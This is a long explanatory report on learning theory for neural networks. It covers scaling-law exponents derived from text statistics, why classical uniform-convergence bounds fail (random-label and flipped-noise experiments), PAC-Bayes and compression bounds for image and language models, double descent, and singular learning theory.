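Cagnetta and colleagues start from the text itself instead of using kernels. They consider a model that has enough parameters and compute but limited data, and ask how much of the preceding text it can use. Their theory needs two measurements, γ and β, which are unrelated to the γ and β in earlier formulas.

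The first describes how much context helps. As the number of preceding tokens n grows, an ideal predictor's uncertainty about the next token falls toward a minimum, and the gap above that minimum shrinks as n^−γ. The second describes how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. The team counted how often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart, compared the counts with chance, and found that the strongest correlation falls as n^−β.

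Counts from D tokens have random errors of about 1/√D, so a correlation at distance n is detectable only if n^−β is larger than that. The useful context length therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). Putting this length into the formula for uncertainty gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. Doubling the useful context takes 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by 20%. The second dataset, WikiText, consists of Wikipedia articles. The table compares the predicted exponents with those measured in GPT-2-style models trained from scratch. The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the points run from smaller to larger datasets.

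| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Measured, first 5 points | First 8 points | First 12 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.172–0.198 | 0.177–0.195 | 0.173–0.185 | 0.149–0.175 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.116–0.166 | 0.132–0.155 | 0.147–0.161 | – |

The result is impressive because Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust γ or β to match the learning curves. The measured exponent for TinyStories drifts downward as larger datasets are included in the fit. This is consistent with the theory, because the predicted scaling with data holds only until the useful context approaches the longest context the model can read.

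The theory also predicts that the loss curves for each context length n should coincide when the data is rescaled by n^(2β) and the loss by n^−γ. For the most part they do. The exception is a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves line up best with a β of about 0.65. That value would give an exponent of 0.25, yet the model's overall learning curve is still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

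The formula holds only if a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach. In a test with contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss from using that context imperfectly fell faster than the rate predicted for the overall loss. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks. Some other architecture might also do better than the formula predicts, as convolutional networks do on certain artificial languages.

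### From an exponent to a forecast

The calculation does not yet give a forecast before training, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of a model trained on their largest dataset. Training may be avoidable, since different architectures gave similar values of γ, as did a method that looks up matching passages in the text instead of training a network. For WikiText, however, only the results for the first three context lengths had settled enough to give a central estimate.

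They also fitted power laws to the loss itself, without subtracting a floor. This is reasonable over a limited range, but it means their exponents are not directly comparable with Chinchilla's, which describe the excess above E. To predict a loss, a forecaster would need the floor and the coefficient as well as the exponent, plus a separate theory for model size if parameters are limited.

A predicted range for the exponent can be correct but too wide to give a developer much guidance. For WikiText, the predicted range of 0.116 to 0.166 means that halving the excess loss could take from 65 to 390 times as much text. The tests also cover only useful contexts of a few tens of tokens, while the largest language models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

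In April 2026, Simon and colleagues concluded that no framework could robustly predict exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they cited Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress. They also warned that exponents may depend on the architecture and optimiser as well as the data. Their conclusion still seems right. Two later papers, Nguyen and Barbier's in May and *Neural Quadratic Forms* in August, derive exponents for simplified models whose power-law structure is assumed.

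In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) give a reason to keep trying, which is that exponents depend on fewer details than exact values and so are often easier to predict. Their shortcut estimates how much data various small networks need before they can learn a task at all. For language, a stronger test of Cagnetta and colleagues' formula would be to measure γ and β on a new text corpus, using a method that needs little compute, and publish the predicted exponent before training the models.

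## Why do classical bounds fail to predict test error?

Uniform convergence bounds, the classical limits on the generalisation gap, require much weaker assumptions than theories of scaling laws because they hold whatever the data look like. For modern networks, the limit is usually far above 100%, because the same networks could have memorised meaningless data. Researchers tried to tighten it by measuring the trained weights, but some of the resulting bounds increased with training set size while the test error fell.

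### From one function to a whole class

Suppose a developer chooses a classifier before looking at any data. Its error rate on D random examples is then an average of D independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far this average can stray from the true error rate:

probability(gap > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Dε²)

Training breaks the assumption, because the computer picks whichever classifier does best on those same examples. Among a thousand candidates, one may do well by luck. A uniform convergence bound deals with this by covering every candidate at once. If the class contains |H| functions, the chance that at least one of them has a gap above ε is at most |H| times the chance for a single function. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a gap of at most

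√[(log|H| + log(2/δ)) / (2D)]

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for one function, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. It depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so it can stay small even for very large classes.

Neural networks are too large for even this bound to be useful. A network with N parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^(32N) functions, so log|H| is about 22N. For a network with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the formula caps the gap between training and test error at about 1,900 percentage points. Lowering the cap to 10 points would take 1.8 billion images. With a single bit per parameter, the cap would still be about 340 points. Getting it below 100 would require describing the whole network in about 144,000 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per parameter, which is why some newer bounds start by compressing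 the network.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting functions is crude, and it fails if the parameters can be any real numbers. A better measure is how flexibly the class can label a set of examples. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of giving each input one of two labels, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways, as long as the points are not on a single line, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

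Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the field's central theorem, which states that for two labels, uniform convergence holds for a function class exactly when its VC dimension is finite. They also warn against using the parameter count as a substitute for VC dimension. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter but infinite VC dimension.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) uses a formula in which the number of training examples, D, needed for a gap of at most ε grows as (V + log(1/δ))/ε², where V is the VC dimension. The gap therefore shrinks roughly as √(V/D). *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) cites a bound of this type for ReLU networks that is proportional to depth times width divided by √D. Without constants, the bound is about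 21, or 2,100%, for a network with five layers of width 1,024 and 60,000 training images.

Rademacher complexity is less pessimistic because it uses the actual inputs and an average labelling instead of the worst one. Let each σ_i be +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, and let each function h answer +1 or −1. The complexity is

the average over σ of the largest value, over all h in the class, of (1/D) Σ σ_i h(x_i)

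Rademacher complexity measures how well the best-fitting function in a class can match random coin tosses, one for each training example. It is 0 for a class with one function, which agrees with half the tosses on average, and 1 for a class that can match any sequence of tosses. With high probability, test error exceeds training error by at most this complexity plus a term that shrinks as 1/√D, where D is the number of training examples. If a class can fit any random labels, this upper bound on test error is therefore at least 100%, which is too loose to predict anything.

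### Training on random labels

The definition of Rademacher complexity suggests an experiment, which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then gave every image a random label from the ten classes and trained the same networks again. The table shows results without regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that discourage memorising).

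| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

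With true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy. With random labels, test accuracy stayed at chance because there was no pattern to learn, but the networks still memorised almost every label. The hyperparameters were the same, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

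Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2D + d weights can fit any labels for D examples with d numbers each. In their construction, every neuron computes the same weighted sum of an example's d numbers, with weights chosen so that no two examples have the same sum. The examples are sorted by this sum, and each neuron's threshold is set just below a different example's sum, so the neuron can correct the output for that example without changing it for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, about 102,000 weights are enough. The smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many.

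With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 90 points. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples has the same value for random labels as for true ones. To be valid for random labels, it must be at least about 90 points, which is far above the Inception network's gap of 14 with true labels. This rules out useful bounds from VC dimension or from Rademacher complexity over the network's whole function class. It also rules out useful bounds from uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model can change when one example is replaced, whatever the labels.

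The functions that gradient descent can reach are not a simple part of the class, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, because in these experiments gradient descent itself found the functions that fit random labels. Explicit regularisation does not make the classical explanation work either. Without any of it, the Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89% to 86%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell further, from 78% to 60%, but this is still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. With dropout and weight decay both on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels.

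Noisy labels cause a related problem. If label noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong on 10% of examples, a network that fits its training data perfectly has a test error at least 10 points above its training error, however much data it is trained on. A classical bound on this gap for a fixed class of functions shrinks to zero as data increases, so it cannot apply to a network that keeps fitting the noise. In practice, people enlarge the network as they add data, which keeps the bound from shrinking.

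The experiment does not rule out a useful bound that depends on the trained weights. A network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels have the same architecture but different weights, so such a bound could be different for each.

### Bounds that use the trained weights

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) and *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur and colleagues, 2017) derive similar bounds that use the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A large margin means small changes to the network would not alter its answer, so the network behaves as if it came from a simpler class of networks.

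The margin means little by itself, because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. The bounds therefore compare the margin with the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input, and the product of these norms limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input.

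For L layers of width n, let s_k be the spectral norm of layer k and r_k the distance its weights have moved from their starting values. Inputs have length at most B. Apart from constants and logarithms, Neyshabur and colleagues' bound is

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + [B L √n / (γ √D)] × (s₁ s₂ … s_L) × √(Σ r_k²/s_k²)

The forecaster can choose γ. A larger value shrinks the second term but leaves more training examples below the margin. Bartlett and colleagues' version measures the distance differently and drops the factor L√n. Networks trained on random labels tend to have larger norms relative to their margins, so these bounds tend to be larger for them than for networks trained on true labels, whereas a bound on the whole class is the same for both.

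The number of parameters is known before training, but the norms and margins are not, so a developer can use the formula only to assess a trained network, not to forecast its test error before training.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter checked whether these bounds at least track the test error as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST digits until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Fixing the margin this way made runs on different amounts of data comparable.

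With one example per batch, test error fell as D^(−0.43). The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as D^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to D. This growth outweighed the √D in the denominator, so both bounds rose at least as fast as D^0.68. The table shows what the measured rates imply for 16 times more data.

| Network | Bound multiplied by | Test error multiplied by |
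|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, batches of 1 | 6.6 | 0.30 |
| Depth 5, batches of 32 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 neurons | 0.83 | 0.38 |

A bound that is far too large can still be informative if it moves with the true error, because a forecaster could rescale it. These bounds can't be used even in this way. The old parameter-counting bound is vacuous, but it does fall as 1/√D. Later bounds replaced the parameter count with norms that seemed smaller but depend on the amount of data.

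The bounds depend heavily on batch size. With batches of 32, they fell as the training set grew, but too slowly. At a fixed 16,384 examples, smaller batches improved test error slightly but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches add noise to the weights, which enlarges the norms without harming the predictions. Setting γ to the median margin did not help, because the bounds still grew as D^0.48 and their first term alone was 50%.

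### A classifier that memorises noise harmlessly

To test whether these failures came from particular formulas, Nagarajan and Kolter built an example in which every bound of this type fails, including one restricted to the classifiers that training produces.

Each input in the example has a short signal part and p noise coordinates, with p much larger than D. The label y is +1 or −1, and the signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector with norm 1/√D. The noise coordinates are Gaussian, each with variance 32/p, so the squared norm of the noise part is about 32.

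The classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and predicts the sign of the sum. The weights start at zero, and each training example adds its input times its label y to them. The signal weights add up to 2Du, because every example pushes them in the same direction. The noise weights become the sum of the D noise parts, each multiplied by its label, so they contain a trace of every training example.

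The table shows what each part contributes to the classifier's total when D = 1,000 and p = 1 million. Each contribution is multiplied by the true label, so a positive total means a correct answer. The ±1 is the typical random variation.

| Example | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise flipped | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

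The noise in a new example is unrelated to the noise the classifier memorised, so the signal determines the prediction, and the classifier is wrong on only about one in 25,000 new examples. It is even less likely to misclassify a training example, because the weights contain a trace of that example's noise, which pushes the output further toward the correct label. Flipping the sign of the noise makes it push strongly toward the wrong label, so the classifier gets every flipped example wrong.

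Uniform convergence fails here because Gaussian noise is symmetric, which makes the flipped dataset as likely as the original. A bound may exclude some unusual datasets, say 5% of them, but it must hold for every classifier learned from the remaining datasets, tested on any of those datasets. Because a dataset and its flipped version are equally likely, excluding 5% still leaves at least 90% of datasets with their flipped versions also included. In each such pair, the classifier learned from one dataset misclassifies every point in the other. The tightest possible bound is therefore almost 100%, even though every classifier in the class has a test error near zero.

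Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same effect in an ordinary network. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. As the number of training points, D, increased from 4,096 to 65,536, test error fell roughly as D^(−0.5). Then they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The new set has the same distribution as the old one, but the network misclassified every point in it, even after training on more than 60,000 points. Two-dimensional slices showed that the boundary between the classes bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. Around new points, the boundary mostly ran between the spheres.

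One conjecture is that deep networks in general learn decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny, complicated distortions near the training data. These distortions rarely affect new examples, but a uniform bound has to account for them.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence for that conjecture is weaker than the theorem about the linear classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter themselves report that the network classifies the moved points correctly when the outer sphere has a radius of 2 instead of 1.1. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) uses the neural tangent kernel to trace the errors at radius 1.1 to a detail of the network. In an infinitely wide ReLU network without biases, making an input 10% longer makes the output 10% larger and leaves its sign unchanged, so a moved point necessarily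 keeps its old class. A large enough bias at the output removes the effect, and so does enough data. The same remedy worked in a finite network of width 1,000. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the spheres do not reveal a deeper problem in neural networks. Their analysis makes the experiment poor evidence about photographs or text, but it doesn't affect the theorem about the linear classifier, which doesn't depend on the experiment.

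NeurIPS accepted Nagarajan and Kolter's paper, but its reviewers were divided. In the published reviews (2019), one wrote, "I don't think that the claim is correct", but gave no reason. Another called the linear construction something of a "straw man" because it uses no regularisation, which is meant to keep the weights small. That reviewer raised the paper's score after Nagarajan and Kolter replied that networks often do well without regularisation and that earlier theory had studied exactly this case. They concede that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay. That seems less likely, at least for constructions like this one, because Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) find in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* that regularisation cannot prevent the memorising there.

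A more technical objection concerns the direction of the gap between training and test error. The flipped dataset makes the classifier look worse than it is, but developers worry about classifiers that look better than they are. The original proof doesn't apply to one-sided bounds, which only limit how far test error can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but they show that existing techniques, including the PAC-Bayesian ones presented as one-sided, in effect control both directions.

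Glasgow and colleagues closed much of this gap by also assuming that the bound must work for a family of possible tasks, not just one. This is reasonable, since someone who already knew the exact task would not need to train a classifier. In the linear example, the family could include tasks where the signal points along u and tasks where it points the opposite way. The class must then include classifiers trained on either kind of data. One of these was trained with the same noise and labels as before, but with the signal reversed. On the original training examples, its signal contributes −4 and its noise +32, so it makes no errors, but it gets nearly every new example from the original task wrong. A one-sided bound that covers this classifier must therefore also be close to 100%.

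Proofs of good performance are still possible in such settings. Glasgow and colleagues proved, for a related linear task and a small two-layer network, that any classifier whose margin is close to the largest achievable has almost no test error when the signal-to-noise ratio is above a certain level. A classifier with half that margin can fail completely. Classical margin bounds improve only gradually as the margin grows, so they cannot capture this sharp change.

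Other researchers keep uniform convergence but apply it to a simpler classifier or a smaller set of functions. Negrea and colleagues accept that it fails for the trained classifier, so they replace that classifier with a surrogate, bound the surrogate's gap, and separately bound how much the two differ. In the linear example, the surrogate could be the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead considers only functions that fit the training set perfectly. This excludes the troublesome pairs, because a classifier does not fit its own flipped dataset. For linear regression with Gaussian data, the resulting bound explains why fitting noise can be harmless. Neither approach yet gives a numerical forecast for a realistic deep network.

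The classical theorems are still correct. They state what guarantees a small gap between training and test error for every possible distribution of data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a network can do well without such a guarantee. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) makes the similar point that uniform convergence may be necessary for learning every task in a class and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one task. Real images and text are a tiny and unusually orderly part of the data the theorems cover, and a bound that ignores this has to be loose enough to hold for random labels too.

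The same mathematics works well once training is over, because a finished network is a single function. If its builders set aside 10,000 test images that they didn't use to train or choose the model, Hoeffding's inequality puts the network's true error within 1.4 percentage points of the measured error, with 95% confidence.

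## Do newer bounds and measures predict generalisation better?

Unlike the classical bounds, newer bounds fall below the error rate of random guessing for many real networks. They are still usually several times larger than the measured error, and most can be computed only after training, when a held-out test set gives a more accurate estimate with less work. So far they have been more useful for explaining why large networks can avoid overfitting than for forecasting.

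### What a small file guarantees

The classical bound for a class of |H| functions divides its permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among them. An unequal division also works. Before looking at the data, a theorist chooses a prior, a set of weights P(h) that add up to at most 1, and gives each function h the share P(h)δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2D)]

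A function with a large weight gets a tight bound, however many other functions the network could have represented.

One useful prior favours functions with short descriptions. If the trained network can be stored in a file of S bits, log(1/P(h)) is at most S log 2 + 2 log S, where the second term accounts for encoding the file's length. The table shows the resulting bound for 50,000 training images at 95% confidence.

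| Size of the file | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8 points |
| 10,000 bits | 26 points |
| 100,000 bits | 83 points |
| 166,000 bits | 107 points |

The last row is the size of a list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes. A network that reproduces such a list also stores it, so the network's file can't be much smaller than the list. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) prove this in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* by counting the possible short files, which are so few that the chance of shortening a random list by 20 bits or more is less than one in 500,000. The bound is therefore vacuous for a network that has memorised random labels, as it should be, and a network with a small file cannot have memorised much noise.

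### Bounds for image classifiers

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from a single network to a distribution Q over networks. If a weight can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 without harming the predictions, we don't need to store its tenth decimal place. In the formula, log(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from the prior P. This divergence is small when a broad range of weights near the prior works well.

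Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to get the first useful bounds for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained fully connected networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. They added random noise to every weight, then used gradient descent to minimise the bound by adjusting the weights and the amount of noise on each. The bound applies to the noisy network, which draws new weights for every prediction.

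| Hidden layers | Test error, original network | Test error, noisy network | Bound, noisy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 neurons | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

For the first network, the divergence is 5,144 nats, or about a sixtieth of a bit per parameter. A sharper form of the theorem also tightens the bound, which would otherwise be about 24%.

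The bounds separate real labels from random ones, which no classical bound on the whole hypothesis class can do, but they rank the networks trained on real labels poorly. The network with three hidden layers has the lowest test error but the second-highest bound. A developer who chose the network with the lowest bound would have picked one tied for the highest test error, although the differences in test error are small.

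Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues made networks compressible from the start. They fixed the random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P, which anyone can regenerate from a seed, and trained only a short list of numbers w:

θ = θ₀ + Pw

They rounded w to a few learned values and stored it with a standard compression code. For MNIST with all ten digits, the file was 0.4 kilobytes and the bound on test error was 11.6%. For CIFAR-10, the file was 1.2 kilobytes and the bound was 58.2%. The simple formula above gives a maximum gap between training and test error of about 26 points for a file of that size, so training error must account for roughly 30 points of the 58.2%. The ordinary convolutional networks in Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments misclassified only 14% to 24% of CIFAR-10 test images. On ImageNet the bound was 93.5%, slightly below the 99.9% error rate of random guessing.

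Better compression would make the bounds much tighter. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gives the example of a network with 10% training error and 30% test error on ImageNet. If the network could be compressed to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the smallest size then possible, the simple formula would give an upper bound of 36% on its test error.

Some published bounds are much tighter, such as 16.6% for CIFAR-10, because they use priors that depend on the data. The researcher trains a network on part of the training set, builds the prior around it, and computes the bound on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues, who obtained the 16.6% bound, caution against drawing strong conclusions from it. In their experiments the divergence from such a prior was nearly zero, so almost all the learning had happened while the prior was being built. The bound is then essentially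 Hoeffding's inequality applied to held-out images, which certifies the network's accuracy without explaining it.

### Bounds for language models

Language models raise two further problems. Their loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero, and the tokens in a document depend on one another. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the first by mixing a little random guessing into every prediction:

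p_smoothed = (1 − α) p + α/V

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The penalty for one token can then never exceed log(V/α), which is about 13 nats for V = 50,000 and α = 0.1. They dealt with the second by counting whole documents as the independent examples. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including one with more than 800 million parameters, and larger models got better bounds. But there are far fewer documents than tokens, so the models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

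Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) count tokens instead in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, using a theorem that allows each token to depend on everything before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, ordinary rounding of the weights provides enough compression to make the bound non-vacuous even for LLaMA2-70B, a model that people use in practice. At 2 bits for each of its 70 billion parameters, the square root in the formula is 0.20, so the gap is at most about a fifth of the range of the loss.

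The guarantee covers only the average loss if each next token were resampled from the true distribution after the same preceding text. It doesn't cover new preceding text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues argue that the guarantee is still informative because many different tokens can plausibly follow a given passage. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this average loss correlated almost perfectly with performance on other datasets.

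Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the result for models trained at Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Let q be the size of the compressed model in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Apart from a negligible term, the compressed model's loss exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

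q log V + v√q + √(2q) + g

where v measures how much the loss varies from token to token and g is the loss added by rounding the weights. With 3 bits per parameter, q is about 1/9. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, a total of 1.8 nats. A model with a training loss of 2 nats is therefore guaranteed a loss below 3.8. That is far better than the 11 nats of random guessing, but the true gap is tiny by comparison, and forecasters routinely predict the loss itself to within a few hundredths of a nat.

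At a fixed number of bits per parameter, q doesn't change with scale. The bound still improves, because v and g fall as models grow. Finzi and colleagues also offer an argument that q itself should fall. Suppose two people have the same untrained model and one wants to send the other the training text. The sender encodes each token with the current model, both then train on it, and they continue to the end. The total cost is the area under the loss curve, and the receiver ends up with both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the cost of the text under the final model leaves an upper estimate of the information in the model:

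Σ (loss on each token when first seen − final model's loss on it)

With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the estimated information comes to about 0.04 nats per token for Chinchilla, or 1.2 bits per parameter. The total grows only as D^0.63, so the information per token falls as the training set grows. For the Pythia models that Finzi and colleagues tested, measuring the information from the rounded weights still gave a tighter bound, and they expect the new estimate to give the tighter one only above 20 to 30 billion parameters.

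### Double descent and benign overfitting

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well on new data. In double descent, test error falls as models grow, rises to a peak near the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Both observations seem to contradict the warning in classical textbooks that a model with no training error has probably fitted noise and will predict badly.

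Linear regression shows both. Suppose a model has N random Gaussian features and D noisy training examples. If several solutions fit the data, it takes the one with the smallest weights, which is also what gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. Fitting the noise then adds an expected squared error, in multiples of the noise variance, of

N/(D − N − 1) for N < D − 1, and D/(N − D − 1) for N > D + 1

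The table gives the values for 100 training examples.

| Parameters | Fits the training data exactly | Error added by fitting noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | no | 0.25 |
| 50 | no | 1.0 |
| 90 | no | 10 |
| 98 | no | 98 |
| 110 | yes | 11 |
| 200 | yes | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | yes | 0.11 |

With close to 100 parameters, the model has almost no choice of solution and needs very large weights to fit every noisy point. With 1,000 parameters, many solutions fit, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise so thinly over the features that it hardly affects new predictions.

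The same preference for small weights can also shrink the signal, which the table leaves out. Overfitting is harmless only if the target depends on a few strong features while many weak ones absorb the noise. For example, the lazy network described earlier, with 10 strong patterns and 1,000 weak ones, fits its 100 noisy labels exactly. If the target consists of strong patterns, this adds only about a fifth of the noise variance to its test error.

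Double descent also appears in deep networks, and *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) notes that the error curve can have any number of peaks. A power law fitted to models on one side of a peak would forecast poorly on the other side.

### A soft preference for simple functions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. His main example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

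penalty = Σ γ^j w_j², with γ > 1

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. The model can fit almost anything, including pure noise, but it uses high powers only when the data demand them. If the points lie on a line, it draws a line. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, whatever the size of the training set. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on what the model can represent. Bounds based on description length reward it, whereas VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise the model for what it could have fitted.

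On this view, large networks do well because most of the weight settings that fit real data are simple. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew weights at random until a set fit the training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as those trained by gradient descent. The bounds are further evidence that the randomness of small batches isn't essential. For MNIST, Lotfi and colleagues got a bound of 11.55% with small batches and 11.20% when every step used the whole training set.

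Chan disagrees in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, calling the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for older PAC-Bayes and uniform-convergence approaches. The two positions differ less than they seem to. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the surrogate without noise weights has a short description and so a good bound, as Wilson would expect, but that bound does not apply to the classifier that training produced.

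A harder objection is that a bound computed from a trained network's file size doesn't explain why the network is simple. For linear regression, theorists can prove that gradient descent is biased towards small weights. For deep networks, Wilson concedes that researchers are only beginning to understand how scale and other factors affect this bias. Finzi and colleagues likewise write that their argument from the loss curve doesn't explain why the complexity is low. The evidence on network size is also mixed. Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds for image models were better for smaller networks, even though larger networks tend to perform better.

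Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a preference for simplicity helps only if it suits the problem. What counts as simple depends on the description language, and almost any function has a short description in some language. They propose measuring description length relative to the information a learner already has. Their ideal learner is impossible to compute, so the proposal doesn't yet give developers a number for predicting generalisation.

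### Measures that only have to rank

A measure that reliably identifies which of two networks has the smaller generalisation gap may be enough for a developer choosing between them, even without a guarantee. One popular candidate is flatness, which is high when the loss barely rises as the weights change. The weights of flat solutions can be stored with less precision, so these solutions should also have better compression bounds. However, doubling the weights of one ReLU layer and halving those of the next can change the measured flatness without changing any prediction.

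Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), across more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained with different hyperparameters. Measures related to flatness, including some taken from PAC-Bayes bounds, correlated best with the generalisation gap. Several measures based on the size of the weights tended to fall as the gap grew, a failure similar to that of the norm-based bounds that grow with more data.

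Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) then proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, for models with many more parameters than examples, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. A measure could still work on photographs or text with the usual algorithms, but it would need support from experiments or assumptions about the data.

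### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers another measure of complexity. In a neural network, many different weight settings compute the same function, so some functions occupy far more of the space of weights than others. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which gives each region of that space a weight according to its fit and its volume. For large D, the learner favours the region with the smallest value of

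D × loss + λ log D

where the loss is the average on the training data and λ is the learning coefficient. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much lower.

Suppose one region has a loss 0.001 nats lower than another but a λ that is higher by 10. With 10,000 examples, the first region's total loss is 10 nats lower but its complexity penalty is 92 nats higher, so the learner settles in the second, simpler region. With a million examples, the difference in loss grows to 1,000 nats and the difference in penalty only to 138, so the learner settles in the first. The switch happens at about 117,000 examples. The theory can thus explain sudden changes during learning, as well as why a huge model need not overfit.

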